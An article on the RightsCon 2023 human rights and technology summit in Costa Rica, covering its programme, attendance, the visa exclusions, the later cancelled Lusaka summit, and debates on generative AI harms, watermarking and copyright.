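# RightsCon 2023 in San José, Costa Rica, and its generative AI debates

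## How the summit was organised and what was on its programme

RightsCon is a conference on human rights and technology that the non-profit organisation Access Now has run since 2011. Access Now supports people whose rights are at risk online with technical help, policy work, campaigns and small grants. The news outlet Context described the conference as one of the few events where officials of large technology companies meet their harshest critics. The twelfth edition took place in San José, Costa Rica, and online from 5 to 8 June 2023. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) widely known, had then been public for six months.

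The first RightsCon, in October 2011, was called the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference and drew about 400 people. Later editions were held in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, then Manila, Brussels, Toronto and, in 2019, Tunis, with returns to California in between. Nearly 3,000 people came to Tunis for more than 450 sessions, according to the Internet Society's *RightsCon 2019*.

San José was due to host the next edition, and the RightsCon call gave its dates as 9 to 12 June 2020. RightsCon's *1330+ session proposals* reports that 1,338 session ideas were submitted. The COVID-19 pandemic then forced the meeting online, where it stayed for three years. In June 2022, as the eleventh edition closed, Access Now announced on the RightsCon blog that the summit would go to Costa Rica after all. It would be a hybrid event, held in person and online at the same time. In a planning note, RightsCon (2022)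 warned that a hybrid event often costs more than twice as much as a purely online or physical one and tends to favour people attending in person.

### From proposal to programme

Access Now fills most of the programme through an open call, in which anyone with a view on technology and human rights may propose a session. Before the 2023 call opened, staff reviewed recent trends and named three subjects on which they wanted more proposals: gender and sexuality, labour and corporate accountability, and the environment. AI was not one of the three, and it comes up mostly in passing in the RightsCon preview of these themes, for instance in a request for sessions on disclosure rules for companies that make AI and surveillance technology.

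The RightsCon call for proposals asked each proposer to choose a category, a format, and whether to meet in person, online or both. The 19 categories, which later became the programme's tracks, listed "Artificial Intelligence" and "Emerging Technologies" separately. Dialogues, roundtables and workshops lasted an hour, invitation-only private meetings lasted 75 minutes, and lightning talks and demonstrations of new tools took about ten. Access Now had renamed its panels "dialogues" in the hope that speakers would talk with the audience rather than at it. About 80 per cent of proposers wanted an in-person or hybrid session, though Access Now had warned that it could afford only a limited number of hybrid ones.

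After the deadline, the proposals went to the Program Committee, a panel of invited experts. Access Now gave the panel's size as more than 70 in one place and more than 60 in another. The committee reviews proposals by category to remove duplicates and identify gaps. In 2023, thematic advisers joined it for the first time to comment on proposals involving gender justice, health, disability rights or the environment. Access Now staff made the final review, and proposers were to hear the result in late March.

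It is less clear how the committee weighs one proposal against another. The RightsCon guide for the following edition lists five criteria: relevant, actionable, original, diverse and participatory. But past proposers wanted more information when Access Now consulted them in calls in the autumn of 2023. According to the RightsCon summary of those calls, they asked for a clearer account of the committee's role, reasons for rejections, and a stated limit on how many sessions one organisation could have.

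Staff choose the sessions for the main stage, called the Studio. The journalist Melissa Chan hosted it in 2023, and Access Now broadcast it to both audiences. It featured half-hour interviews and 45-minute conversations among three or four experts. RightsCon's announcement of the Studio listed five topics, including China's role in the surveillance technology trade, journalism in Central America, and "alternative, liberatory approaches" to AI.

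Some of RightsCon's money comes from the companies under discussion. Context named Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the 2023 sponsors. RightsCon's (2023) sponsor pack offered four tiers, from $10,000 to $100,000, and said the income supported free tickets. In 2019 Access Now had given away 2,087 tickets, 74 per cent of the total, while a paid ticket typically cost $850. Sponsors got logos, tickets, booths and the chance to host a meal or a party. The standard tiers did not include a place in the reviewed programme, although a sponsor who paid well above them could join the opening or closing ceremony on stage. Money and content were therefore partly separated, but the pack does not show whether sponsorship had any informal influence.

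### Attendance and size

In the RightsCon outcomes report, Access Now counted 8,332 participants from 174 countries, with 2,871 attending in person and 5,466 online, although these two figures add up to five more than the total. There were 638 sessions and 689 organisations. Civil society, meaning non-governmental organisations, activists and community groups, made up 50.6 per cent of participants, academics 12.3 per cent, the private sector 8.8 per cent and governments 5.1 per cent.

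Access Now called this the largest RightsCon to date. It was the largest by number of sessions, hours of programming and in-person attendance, but not by total attendance, since RightsCon (2022) reported 9,352 participants at the previous year's all-online edition. The organisers had hoped for at least 2,500 people in San José and 7,500 online. In-person attendance exceeded their target, but online attendance fell about 2,000 short.

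Some sources give other figures, most of which are earlier. The session count went from "400+" in the first announcements to more than 660 when RightsCon (2023) released the session list, and ended at 638. The number of tracks was "15+" in the autumn preview and 19 in the call and the final programme. Some later listings give 169 countries instead of 174, and some give the closing date as 9 June, as originally planned.

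In the survey after the summit, 65.8 per cent of respondents said the programme was too large to navigate. Among session organisers, 89.5 per cent rated the experience good or excellent, but only 55 per cent said their session had achieved what they wanted. In the consultation calls, people complained of overcrowded rooms, short slots and nowhere to talk informally, and some asked for fewer sessions. Access Now promised a leaner programme for 2025.

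### Did AI dominate?

Accounts of RightsCon 2023 differ most on how prominent AI was. Context reported that "artificial intelligence dominated the debate at RightsCon," with dozens of panels and speakers on its harms and regulation, a marked increase on earlier years. In the outcomes report, however, the top three categories were online hate and violence, tactics and contexts for activists, and digital security for communities.

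The dates only partly support one possible explanation, that people had to propose their sessions before generative AI became a public concern. Access Now planned to open the call for proposals in late October 2022 and had opened it by 15 November, when it updated its planning note to mention the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The call closed on 12 January 2023, so anyone who tried the chatbot in its first days still had six weeks to propose a session about it.

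People evidently did. When RightsCon (2023) described the trends among the proposals, generative AI came first, with ideas on synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered), regulation, bias and copyright. A year earlier the headline trends in the account by RightsCon (2022) had been digital authoritarianism, whistleblowers and the metaverse. The numbers moved much less than the descriptions did. RightsCon (2024) later released the count of proposals per category:

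| Category | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and emerging technologies | 107 | 72 | 76 | 91 |
| Tactics and contexts for activists | 92 | 116 | 152 | 172 |
| Online hate and violence | – | 75 | 146 | 131 |
| Digital security for communities | – | 82 | 136 | 117 |

Total proposals rose by about 60 per cent between 2022 and 2023, to 1,882, while those listed under AI rose by four, to 76. AI's share fell from about 6 per cent to 4. However, the 2023 column adds up to only 1,831 and has 18 categories, while the 2023 call had 19. The missing 51 proposals may well be the ones under "Emerging Technologies", which Access Now afterwards merged with AI. Counting all of them as AI gives 127, or just under 7 per cent of the total, so AI's share at most rose slightly in the first call that ChatGPT could have influenced.

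The 2025 column is the better test of the timing explanation. Access Now collected those proposals in 2024, when generative AI was already widely known, and the combined category still drew only 91 out of roughly 1,800. If the early deadline had kept AI out of the top three, AI should have ranked higher once the deadline no longer mattered, but it did not.

Timing may still have shaped the mood at the summit, because most of the political attention to AI came after the selection. Within three months of the committee's work:

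- On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate and spoke in favour of licensing powerful models.
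- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- On 14 June, six days after RightsCon closed, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28. During the summit itself, Context reported, talks in the Parliament had broken down over police use of facial recognition.

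Access Now was due to reply to session proposers in late March, at about the time of the open letter. Sessions accepted under other categories could therefore have turned to AI by June without being recategorised, and a reporter might have heard AI discussed in sessions listed under elections or content moderation. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because the outcomes report ranks the categories without giving session or attendance numbers for each, and most recordings are open only to those who registered.

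The two accounts may not conflict. Access Now ran about one session for every three proposals. At that rate, the AI proposals would have yielded about 26 sessions, or 43 if the missing 51 proposals are included. Either figure counts as "dozens" but is a small part of the 638 sessions. The ranking in the outcomes report contains the same three categories that had drawn the most proposals, so it probably reflects what a community of activists and digital security trainers works on from year to year, and is a poor guide to what people discussed informally at the summit.

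RightsCon's press page, *What’s on the agenda*, listed AI among five themes for journalists and suggested the researchers Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane as speakers on it. Gebru also headed the list of confirmed speakers in Access Now's *Free press passes for RightsCon Costa Rica (June 5-8, 2023)* (2023). Some participating organisations emphasised other subjects. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of groups working on internet rights, had announced in APC (2023) that it would concentrate on gender and sexuality, the environment and cybersecurity. The Internet Society's *8 lessons on digital human rights from the conference RightsCon 2023* covers such matters as Indigenous communities, funders and the right to repair devices, but none of its lessons concerns AI. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *Activists and experts assemble in Costa Rica to protect human rights*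 (2023) put AI first among the challenges facing participants.

AI was only one of Context's five takeaways from the summit. Another was encryption. The heads of WhatsApp and Signal defended private messaging against proposals in the United States, Britain and Australia that could make encrypted apps harder to run. A third was spyware. Participants crowded for all four days around a table where security researchers checked phones for it. The other two were whistleblowers from technology companies and the more than 300 people who could not enter Costa Rica because of visa problems.

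## Latin American participation and the people refused entry

Access Now moves RightsCon to a different country each time so that more people can reach it. The summit's director, Nikki Gladstone, told Context that Access Now chose Costa Rica because the event had never come to Central America. It was the second edition in Latin America, after Rio de Janeiro in 2012, although Quiroz (2023) called it the first in *RightsCon*, an article for the development organisation Hivos.

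### Who took part, by region

Access Now counted participants by region, putting those in San José and those online together:

| Region | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2,220 | 26.6% |
| Europe | 2,023 | 24.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,863 | 22.4% |
| Africa | 1,036 | 12.4% |
| Asia Pacific | 856 | 10.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 337 | 4.0% |

The rows add up to 8,335, three more than the official total. Latin America and the Caribbean ranked third even though the host country was in the region, but it probably made up a larger share of in-person participants. Among them, Costa Rica had the second-largest group, Mexico the fourth and Brazil the fifth. Access Now did not give the sizes of these groups or a regional breakdown of in-person attendance.

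It did say that the Global Majority, its term for people from Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and other regions outside the rich West, made up 52 per cent. The four matching rows add up to 4,092 people, or 49 per cent, about 240 people short of that share. Those 240 people may be counted in the row for Europe, because Access Now's *An open letter to the RightsCon community* (2023) includes Eastern Europe and Central Asia in the Global Majority. But the 52 per cent describes "the top countries represented", so it could be a share of countries rather than people.

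Africa's share of registered participants grew faster than any other region's, from 7 per cent in 2020 to 12 per cent in 2023. The table does not show how many of the 1,036 Africans who registered reached San José.

### The Latin American part of the programme

RightsCon's press page listed "digital authoritarianism in Latin America and the Caribbean" first among its themes for journalists, and two of the three speakers it suggested worked on migration. The main regional coalition to come out of the summit, #MigrarSinVigilancia ("migrate without surveillance"), also focused on migration. More than 20 organisations launched it to protect the personal data of migrants and asylum seekers through research, campaigns and lobbying. Access Now cautions that much of the work behind such launches began before the summit, so the coalition may have started before it went public in San José.

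Hivos brought several newcomers, among them Marciely Tupari and Alana Manchineri of COIAB, which coordinates Indigenous organisations in the Brazilian Amazon. They explained how they protect themselves online and counter disinformation that favours the industries clearing the forest. Brazil's parliament was then debating a bill that, according to Quiroz, would end Indigenous peoples' ownership of their lands. At the summit, the two women briefed staff from the office of the regional rapporteur for freedom of expression on the bill and on violence against environmental activists. Quiroz writes that the two women's presence drew attention because Indigenous leaders seldom attend technology events in person.

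Hivos also held a closed session with two other groups, PROMSEX and Derechos Digitales, for 40 national and regional organisations. Participants described online and physical violence against women and LGBTIQ+ people. They were most worried that groups opposed to their rights were taking up positions in parliaments, ministries and the Inter-American human rights system. They left with a draft manifesto.

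Other regional contributions were smaller. *Una comunidad del espacio vacío del mapa digital*, from the public university TEC, describes a presentation by TEC staff and two members of Erizo Juan Santamaría, a Costa Rican community, on the technology they build together. On the last morning, after the main party, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee ran a session on the gender gap in internet access. Tresca (2023) reported in *Relatório de viagem* that few people came.

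### How the visa arrangement failed

The visa problem grew out of an attempt to make entry easier. *Launching the RightsCon Costa Rica participant support initiatives* describes Access Now's arrangement with Costa Rica's Migration Office to reduce visa requirements and process applications for visas on arrival. From 31 January to 7 April 2023, anyone who needed a visa could file a request through Access Now for free. Applicants were to hear the authorities' decision by 28 April, and those approved would receive their visas at the airport. The route was optional, but Access Now directed people to it.

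The accounts contain little about May. In a note attached to *Passport and visa systems must not exclude members*, Access Now says the Costa Rican government broke its commitments in the final days before the event. In *Rights Con Costa Rica 2023*, McClearn (2023), a participant, dates the refusal to two days before the opening. By then it was too late for most people to try anything else, and Access Now conceded that its process had left them few alternatives. Shortly before the summit, Costa Rica also ended visa-free entry for one country, which Access Now does not name.

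More than 300 people from 64 countries, almost all of them from the Global Majority, could not travel to the conference. About ten times as many attended in person.

Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, rejected the blame. In a video statement that Context quoted, he said that the government had not stopped these 300 people and that they had failed to meet the minimum requirements for entry. Even if this is true, the government could still be responsible. The arrangement existed so that people would not need documents that many of them could not easily obtain. If officials went back to the ordinary requirements at the last moment, applicants would have failed them because they had relied on the arrangement. The minister's defence depends on whether Costa Rica had agreed to relax the rules, which he did not address in the quoted remarks.

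Access Now's account is also incomplete. It quotes no text from the agreement and doesn't make clear how far the applications had progressed. McClearn writes that the 300 had already been "granted" visas on arrival, while Access Now says only that they had applied and did not receive them. Withdrawing visas that officials had already approved would be a much clearer breach of the agreement than never approving them.

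Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer at Media Rights Agenda, which defends freedom of expression, was one of those affected. Okonkwo was due to speak at the summit and told Context of having applied for a visa several months ahead. When no visa came, Okonkwo cancelled the trip and asked to join online, and the visa rejection arrived later.

### Treatment at the border

A visa did not guarantee easy entry. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenya-based member of Access Now's board, wrote on Twitter that Costa Rican border agents had singled out many Black and brown participants and held them for up to three hours, and that the authorities later deported some. In its August letter, Access Now also described racial profiling, arbitrary detention and racist harassment, some of it in transit countries rather than Costa Rica, but gave no numbers. The claim of deportations rests on Nyabola's account. The minister's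 remarks, as Context quoted them, concern only people without visas.

To prepare for possible problems, Access Now had lawyers and security experts on its own team and had hired a local company to help at the airport. It later wrote that these efforts fell short, and that during the summit it had relied on the people who had been harmed to guide its response.

Access Now's Community Support Fund was also small relative to the problem. It paid $126,083 to 86 people, an average of about $1,470, for travel, accommodation, internet access and translation. The visa failure kept out more than three times as many people as the fund supported. Access Now planned to notify grant recipients on 11 April, more than two weeks before the visa decisions were due, so a person could have secured funding for the fare and then been unable to travel. How often that happened is unknown.

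### What the summit lost

Context reported that several speakers on panels about Africa could not take part in person. Nobody seems to have counted the sessions affected. The hybrid format reduced the harm, since speakers without visas could still take part online. Anyone who switched to online attendance would still count towards the totals above, so those figures don't show most of the exclusion.

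People who attend a conference by video miss the conversations outside its sessions. Kathryn Nwajiaku-Dahou of the British think tank ODI told Context that the real political work at such meetings happens in the corridors. The Amazonian activists' meeting with the rapporteur's staff is a fair example, since it could happen without planning because both groups were in the building.

### Protest and apology

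The exclusions became a subject of the summit itself. On its second day, Timnit Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia, said that "the biggest apartheid system that exists today is the visa system". More than 100 organisations signed a joint statement, published by Access Now during the week, asking governments that host civil society meetings to commit formally to a clear entry process for all participants. They wrote that governments whose visas help holders enter other countries should grant them generously to human rights defenders and journalists. They also wanted activists to have access to the diplomatic channels that help officials attend UN meetings.

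Another passage called on technology companies to ensure that people from the Global Majority can take part in events the companies host or attend. The sponsors Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign as organisations, although one Meta employee and one Amazon employee signed as individuals.

Visa problems also keep people from events in other countries. The development news outlet Devex cites data showing that 9 per cent of European and North American academics run into visa problems, compared with 33 per cent of those from Africa and 40 per cent from Asia. The Ugandan climate activist Hamira Kobusingye told Context that she failed to get visas in 2023 for a UN water conference in New York and climate talks in Bonn. San José was different because the organisers had negotiated a way around the usual visa obstacle, and people who relied on it were in a worse position when it failed.

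In August 2023, Access Now published an apology instead of its usual post-summit report on outcomes and the date of the next summit. It said it took responsibility for the harm, thanked the mostly Black and brown women activists who were holding it to account, and promised to be more open about how it picks host countries. More than 700 people registered for the 19 consultation calls that followed. According to Access Now's summary, the exclusions came up in almost every call, whatever the topic, and participants described the physical, financial and emotional strain on themselves and their colleagues. Five of the calls dealt with barriers to travel, region by region.

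### Later summits and their hosts

During the San José summit, Access Now was still referring to a RightsCon in 2024, but none took place. RightsCon's report on the travel calls shows that the organisers then expected to meet in South Korea, but the next summit was held in Taipei in February 2025. Access Now counted 5,689 participants there, including a record 3,249 in person. Online attendance was less than half that of 2023, and the programme shrank from 638 sessions to 543.

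Access Now chose Lusaka, Zambia, for RightsCon 2026, keeping a 2023 promise to return to Africa. Nighat Dad, a member of the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, saw this as a chance to correct the imbalance left by the Costa Rican visa refusals. Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) shows that the organisers prepared more carefully this time. They visited Zambia three times, signed a public memorandum with the Ministry of Technology and Science, obtained a signed invitation for participants who needed visas, and agreed with officials on how to handle online visa applications. They expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online from 5 to 8 May.

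By Access Now's account, the arrangement fell apart within three days:

- On 27 April, a day after a government press release had endorsed the summit, the ministry telephoned to say that Chinese diplomats were pressing Zambia because Taiwanese activists planned to attend. Soon afterwards immigration officers were telling arriving participants that the event was off.
- On the evening of 28 April, a public holiday, state-owned media announced that the government had postponed it.
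- On 29 April the ministry sent its first written explanation, over WhatsApp. It asked for more information on the topics of discussion, to ensure that they fitted "Zambia's national values".

Several sources then told Access Now informally that, to lift the postponement, the organisers would have to moderate certain topics and exclude groups at risk, including the Taiwanese, both in person and online. Access Now refused, and the summit did not take place. The San José summit had gone ahead without the people Costa Rica kept out, but many of them could follow it online. The conditions reported for Lusaka would have ruled out online access for the excluded groups and required Access Now to exclude them itself.

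The extent of China's responsibility is harder to establish. Access Now relies on what Zambian officials and unnamed intermediaries told it. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not independently verify a Chinese role, though it noted that China had paid a reported $60 million to refurbish the conference centre in 2020. Zambia publicly gave other reasons. It cited national values, and Semafor reported that its technology minister said some speakers still needed administrative and security clearance.

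Circumstantial evidence supports Access Now's version. A week earlier, according to Taiwan, Chinese pressure had led three Indian Ocean states to bar its president's plane from their airspace (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly also objected to planned discussions of China's digital repression (Freedom House, *TNR Watch*, 2026).

Domestic politics may also have played a part, as the title of Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision* suggests. Dad reports in *RightsCon Was Canceled, But There Was Still A Lot To Learn* that some Zambian activists feared a wider silencing of critics before the August general election. The two explanations are compatible, since a government already wary of a large gathering of activists would have had less reason to resist outside pressure.

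About 100 of the people who had already reached Lusaka met informally anyway. Access Now acknowledged in an interview with Daily Maverick (2026) that participants had lost money and opportunities.

After a survey drew more than 1,400 responses, the organisers turned to a format that needs no host country. Access Now's *RightsCon Continues* (2026) announced a 24-hour online summit on resilience and movement building for 22 September 2026, with direct support from the Internet Society and Sweden's development agency. Access Now's *RightsCon program* promised just over 50 sessions, about a tenth of what the organisers had planned for Lusaka. For in-person contact, they planned an official RightsCon presence at other organisations' events in Portugal, Mauritius, Spain and, in December, Kenya.

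## What was argued about generative AI and algorithmic harms

On 24 May 2023, twelve days before the summit opened, its organiser, Access Now, published an explainer called *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*. It is the fullest statement of the organiser's views on the subject. For most of the AI sessions, the only surviving record is a preview that the hosts wrote to attract an audience. These previews show what the speakers planned to discuss, which may differ from what they said.

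The explainer briefly describes how developers feed a learning algorithm huge amounts of text or images, the algorithm extracts patterns, and the finished model uses them to predict what is likely to follow a prompt. Facial recognition uses the same kind of prediction, but a generative system uses its predictions to produce new content. The process does not check whether a plausible sentence is true. When Access Now's staff asked ChatGPT for the organisation's most relevant publications on AI, it listed five convincing titles, only one of which existed.

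Access Now treated several dangers as real. Models reproduce the bias in their training data. The avatar app Lensa, built on an image generator, gave Black, Asian and Latina women sexualised and even nude pictures of themselves without their consent. Companies add filters against such output, but users can easily get round them, and the people who label the material that filters should catch often earn little for looking at horrific content all day. Access Now also believed that generative AI made disinformation campaigns cheaper. It expected all these problems to add to older algorithmic harms, meaning harm to people's rights from automated systems, such as welfare software that accuses innocent people of fraud. It classed as myths the ideas that these systems were conscious or "superintelligent", might seize power, or could take over work requiring accuracy or expertise.

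Access Now favoured banning some uses of AI but saw no strong call for a ban on generative models. It wanted companies to follow human rights standards and existing law, and pointed out that Italy's data protection authority had already suspended ChatGPT under European privacy rules. It also endorsed a test from the researchers Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, under which a system is not ready for wide release if it can't meet the expectations of the people it is most likely to harm. Birhane was due to speak on the last day with Daniel Leufer of Access Now, in a session called "Big model, big problems? Responsibly releasing generative AI". Mozilla's preview (2023) gives only the session's title and speakers.

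### Present harms and extinction

The one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI came out six days after the explainer. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit behind the statement, said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that institutions should be in place before AI caught the world off guard in the same way. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks listed several ways AI could do such damage, including people using it to create bioweapons. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) cites the statement's preamble, which explained that the organisers kept it short because experts found it hard to voice their worst fears. Hendrycks also called for action on misinformation and malicious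 use, and did not think people had to choose between addressing present and future risks.

Meredith Whittaker told Context in San José that doomsday predictions about AI overshadowed harms that researchers had spent years documenting, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Whittaker had left Google's AI research in 2019 and now led the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. In an interview at the summit with the Indian news site The Wire, summarised in *Signal App Head on Govt Threats to Break Encryption*, she also accused large technology companies of using apocalyptic language as a distraction. Shortly afterwards, she told Hendrix (2023), in *A Conversation with Meredith Whittaker, President of Signal*, that the existential risk that worried her was climate change, and that data centres were adding to it through their demand for water and energy.

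Most participants seem to have been closer to Whittaker's view. Quiroz reports that AI governance drew more attention than any other topic, largely because of ChatGPT, and that the question "on everyone's lips" was how to keep bias and stereotypes out of AI.

The two positions contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Access Now was describing GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard, while the statement concerned more advanced systems that did not yet exist. Models' lack of consciousness doesn't rule out the bioweapons scenario, because a human would supply the intent. Whittaker's point about motive doesn't disprove the danger either, especially since one prominent signatory, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had just quit Google. But her point is a good reason for caution when executives who warn of catastrophe also offer to help write the rules.

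The events of 2025 and 2026 did not settle whether AI could cause extinction. But Access Now had based its argument partly on comparing the models to a phone's autocomplete. That comparison no longer offers much reassurance, because by 2026 AI systems were doing expert work in programming and mathematics.

Timnit Gebru was the best-known critic on the speaker list, but there is almost no record of Gebru's part in this debate at the summit. The one remark that Context reported was about visas. Gebru's views that spring are well documented elsewhere. In Pringle's (2023) interview, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*, Gebru compared the AI boom to a gold rush whose profits go to people outside the crush. Gebru had also co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*,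 which Gebru and the paper's other authors wrote in answer to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, argued that the harms were "real and present" and came from the people and companies deploying the systems. It called on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. When Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existential", a civil society coalition objected in a letter published by Free Press, a media rights advocacy group.

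### How fakes discredit real footage

WITNESS, a non-profit that helps people use video to document abuses, planned a session called "Fortifying Community Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media" for the last afternoon. In its preview, WITNESS (2023) asked how generative AI might help human rights defenders, and how to keep footage filmed at great risk from getting lost among all the other content.

In March 2023, WITNESS brought more than 20 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists from six African countries to Nairobi for two days of talks that fed into the discussions at RightsCon. Vazquez Llorente, Castellanos and Agunwa report that "shallow fakes", images edited without AI, still worried people in such communities most. But participants also feared the "liar's dividend", in which people dismiss real footage as AI-generated. If a bystander films soldiers beating a prisoner,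 for example, the army can say that AI made the video, because the public knows that it could have. The denial takes no effort, whereas a newsroom may need days and a forensic specialist to rebut it. Participants also expected people to plant fakes to "poison the well", so that an activist who shared one would lose credibility for everything else.

Human Rights Watch's *Pandora's Box*, an interview from the month before the summit, describes how the same threat would affect groups that collect evidence of abuses. They would face believable fabrications and have to put more work into verification.

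The participants in Nairobi wanted responsibility to be shared by everyone from the researchers who build the underlying models to the platforms that spread the results, rather than fall on viewers or people filming. Local fact-checkers needed access to detection tools, but if everyone had access, a forger could test a fake repeatedly until it passed. As a compromise, WITNESS was piloting a rapid response group to which fact-checkers could send suspicious material.

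The documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* had used AI to replace the faces of people in danger, and some participants thought AI avatars could protect whistleblowers in the same way.

The fear about false denials was justified. In September 2025, for example, Donald Trump dismissed a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window as probably AI-made, although an official had already told reporters that it showed maintenance work. Trump added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. The related prediction that a flood of fakes would corrupt elections looks weaker. In July 2024, during a year of many elections, Access Now itself asked in an article whether the alarm was "much ado about nothing".

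### Labelling and its limits

A natural response to fakes is to mark them. The mark can be a visible caption, an attached record of the file's origin and changes (its provenance), or a watermark, a signal hidden in the content for software to detect.

WITNESS's other session on the subject was a workshop, "Labeling Generative AI as a Creative Act", with the media technologist shirin anlen. According to the preview, people who make synthetic media tend to see labels as an unwelcome warning that links their work with disinformation. Participants were to try treating the label as part of the artwork. If that worked, more artists might label their work willingly, but people who intend to deceive would still have no reason to do so.

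Hidden watermarks don't depend on the user's goodwill, but they have other weaknesses, which Access Now's *Watermarking & generative AI* covered that September. Text is the hardest to watermark. In one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours words from one half. About 50 per cent of the words in ordinary writing would fall in that half, so a detector with the key only has to count them. If 130 of 200 words are favoured ones, the total is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100, which would almost never happen by chance. If 13 of 20 are, the proportion is the same, but unmarked text would score at least that high about one time in eight. Short texts, which make up most of what chatbots produce, therefore can't carry a reliable watermark. A user can remove the watermark from longer texts by having a second model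 rephrase them.

Images, audio and video have more room than text for a hidden watermark. For these media, Access Now was mainly concerned with whom the watermark would identify. A watermark that identified the person who wrote the prompt could help a government find a dissident. Identifying only the model would be safer, but it could still harm people such as a dyslexic writer who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a text and then gets no credit for it. Access Now concluded that users should decide whether their content carries a watermark, which would protect dissidents but also let forgers opt out.

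Labels also do little about the liar's dividend. A watermark can show that a file is synthetic, but its absence does not prove that a file is real, so watermarking does not help the bystander who filmed the soldiers. Provenance records could help by showing that footage came from a camera. But Vazquez Llorente and colleagues warn that if audiences come to expect such records, they may distrust footage from people who cannot safely attach one.

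Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* proposes the modest goal of making evasion hard enough that software can identify most content from popular models. It predicts that watermarks will be of limited use when the stakes are high. Even that modest goal was still some way off when *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined widely used image generators and found that only a minority had adequate watermarking, although the law in many places was beginning to require it.

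### Art and copyright

On the afternoon of 6 June, Artists at Risk Connection, a programme of the writers' organisation PEN America, held a panel on AI and artistic production. The speakers it announced were mostly from Brazil and Argentina: the Brazilian copyright researcher Alice Lana, the Brazilian tattoo artist Helen Fernandes, the Argentine muralist Elian Chali, and Franco Giandana Gigena, an Argentine lawyer at Access Now.

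Artists at Risk Connection's *ARC @ RightsCon 2023* (2023) is a preview, and no account of the discussion seems to exist. It raises two separate legal questions: whether anybody owns a machine-generated picture, given that copyright protects original work by human beings, and whether developers may train their systems on artists' work without a licence. The preview describes the machine as working through "a process similar to that of human thought", which seems to conflict with Access Now's explainer, which describes models as only predicting and understanding nothing. The difference matters for copyright because developers have a better claim to use other people's pictures if their system learns as an art student does than if it recombines those pictures.

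US courts have since begun to answer both questions, though their rulings don't bind courts in Brazil or Argentina. In March 2025 an appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. That June a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books but could not keep a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

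### Who gains power and who sets the rules

"AI is reinforcing the power of big tech," Courtney Radsch told Context at the summit. Radsch was a fellow at a UCLA technology law institute that hosted two roundtables on AI regulation at the event. Radsch said this was happening because AI depends on data and so "increases the data-fication of everything". Companies that already hold a lot of data can build better systems, and every company gains a new motive to record what people do.

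Radsch's conclusion has held up better than the reason for it. OpenAI had no large social network or search engine to draw on and trained its early models on text from the open internet. Computing power, which Whittaker and Human Rights Watch both named alongside data, was harder to get. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leading developers, and Chinese companies were releasing strong models for anyone to download, so the older giants had competitors. But OpenAI and Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google and relied heavily on their data centres.

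Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, made the industry's case at the opening ceremony. He said that responsible AI had a role to play, but that the technology carried risks and needed "to be led by human rights standards". Google's published AI principles at that time ruled out products whose purpose contravened human rights. Human Rights Watch had argued a month earlier that such promises put too much trust in self-governance, since a company can change its own rules. Google changed its rules in February 2025, revising guidelines that had kept its AI out of surveillance and weapons, according to Access Now's *AI Action Summit*. The new version still mentions human rights but no longer lists excluded uses.

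Three other speakers had warned about self-regulation on the summit's first full day of sessions: Agustina del Campo, who directs a centre for the study of freedom of expression, Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation, and the digital rights advocate Victoire Rio. They were discussing the staff and methods that companies use against online abuse, and several recent shocks, including ChatGPT. According to the Atlantic Council, which hosted the session, they agreed that the greatest risk was shaping industry practice from a Western perspective and leaving no room for the Global Majority. They also feared that self-regulation would become the norm and that both companies and states would escape blame for the resulting harm. However, they welcomed the growth of a profession that outsiders could talk to.

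Laws can have the same Western bias as company policies. The participants in Nairobi wanted regional networks to watch for African governments copying European or American legislation without considering local conditions. According to Amnesty International's *Join Amnesty Tech at RightsCon 2023* (2023), Dad was also due to speak in a session by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh on whether the EU's platform rules deepen inequalities elsewhere. The concern persisted in 2025, when international experts on freedom of expression addressed the position of Global Majority voices in a joint declaration on AI, published by the OSCE, a European security organisation.

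### Automated moderation of Arabic

Much of the discussion of algorithmic harms was about systems older than ChatGPT. Amnesty International, for instance, planned a session on the cameras that feed facial recognition in New York. Volunteers had mapped the cameras after the police refused to release information. The clearest account of a harm from the summit itself is Quiroz's description of a Hivos session on the removal of lawful posts in Arabic.

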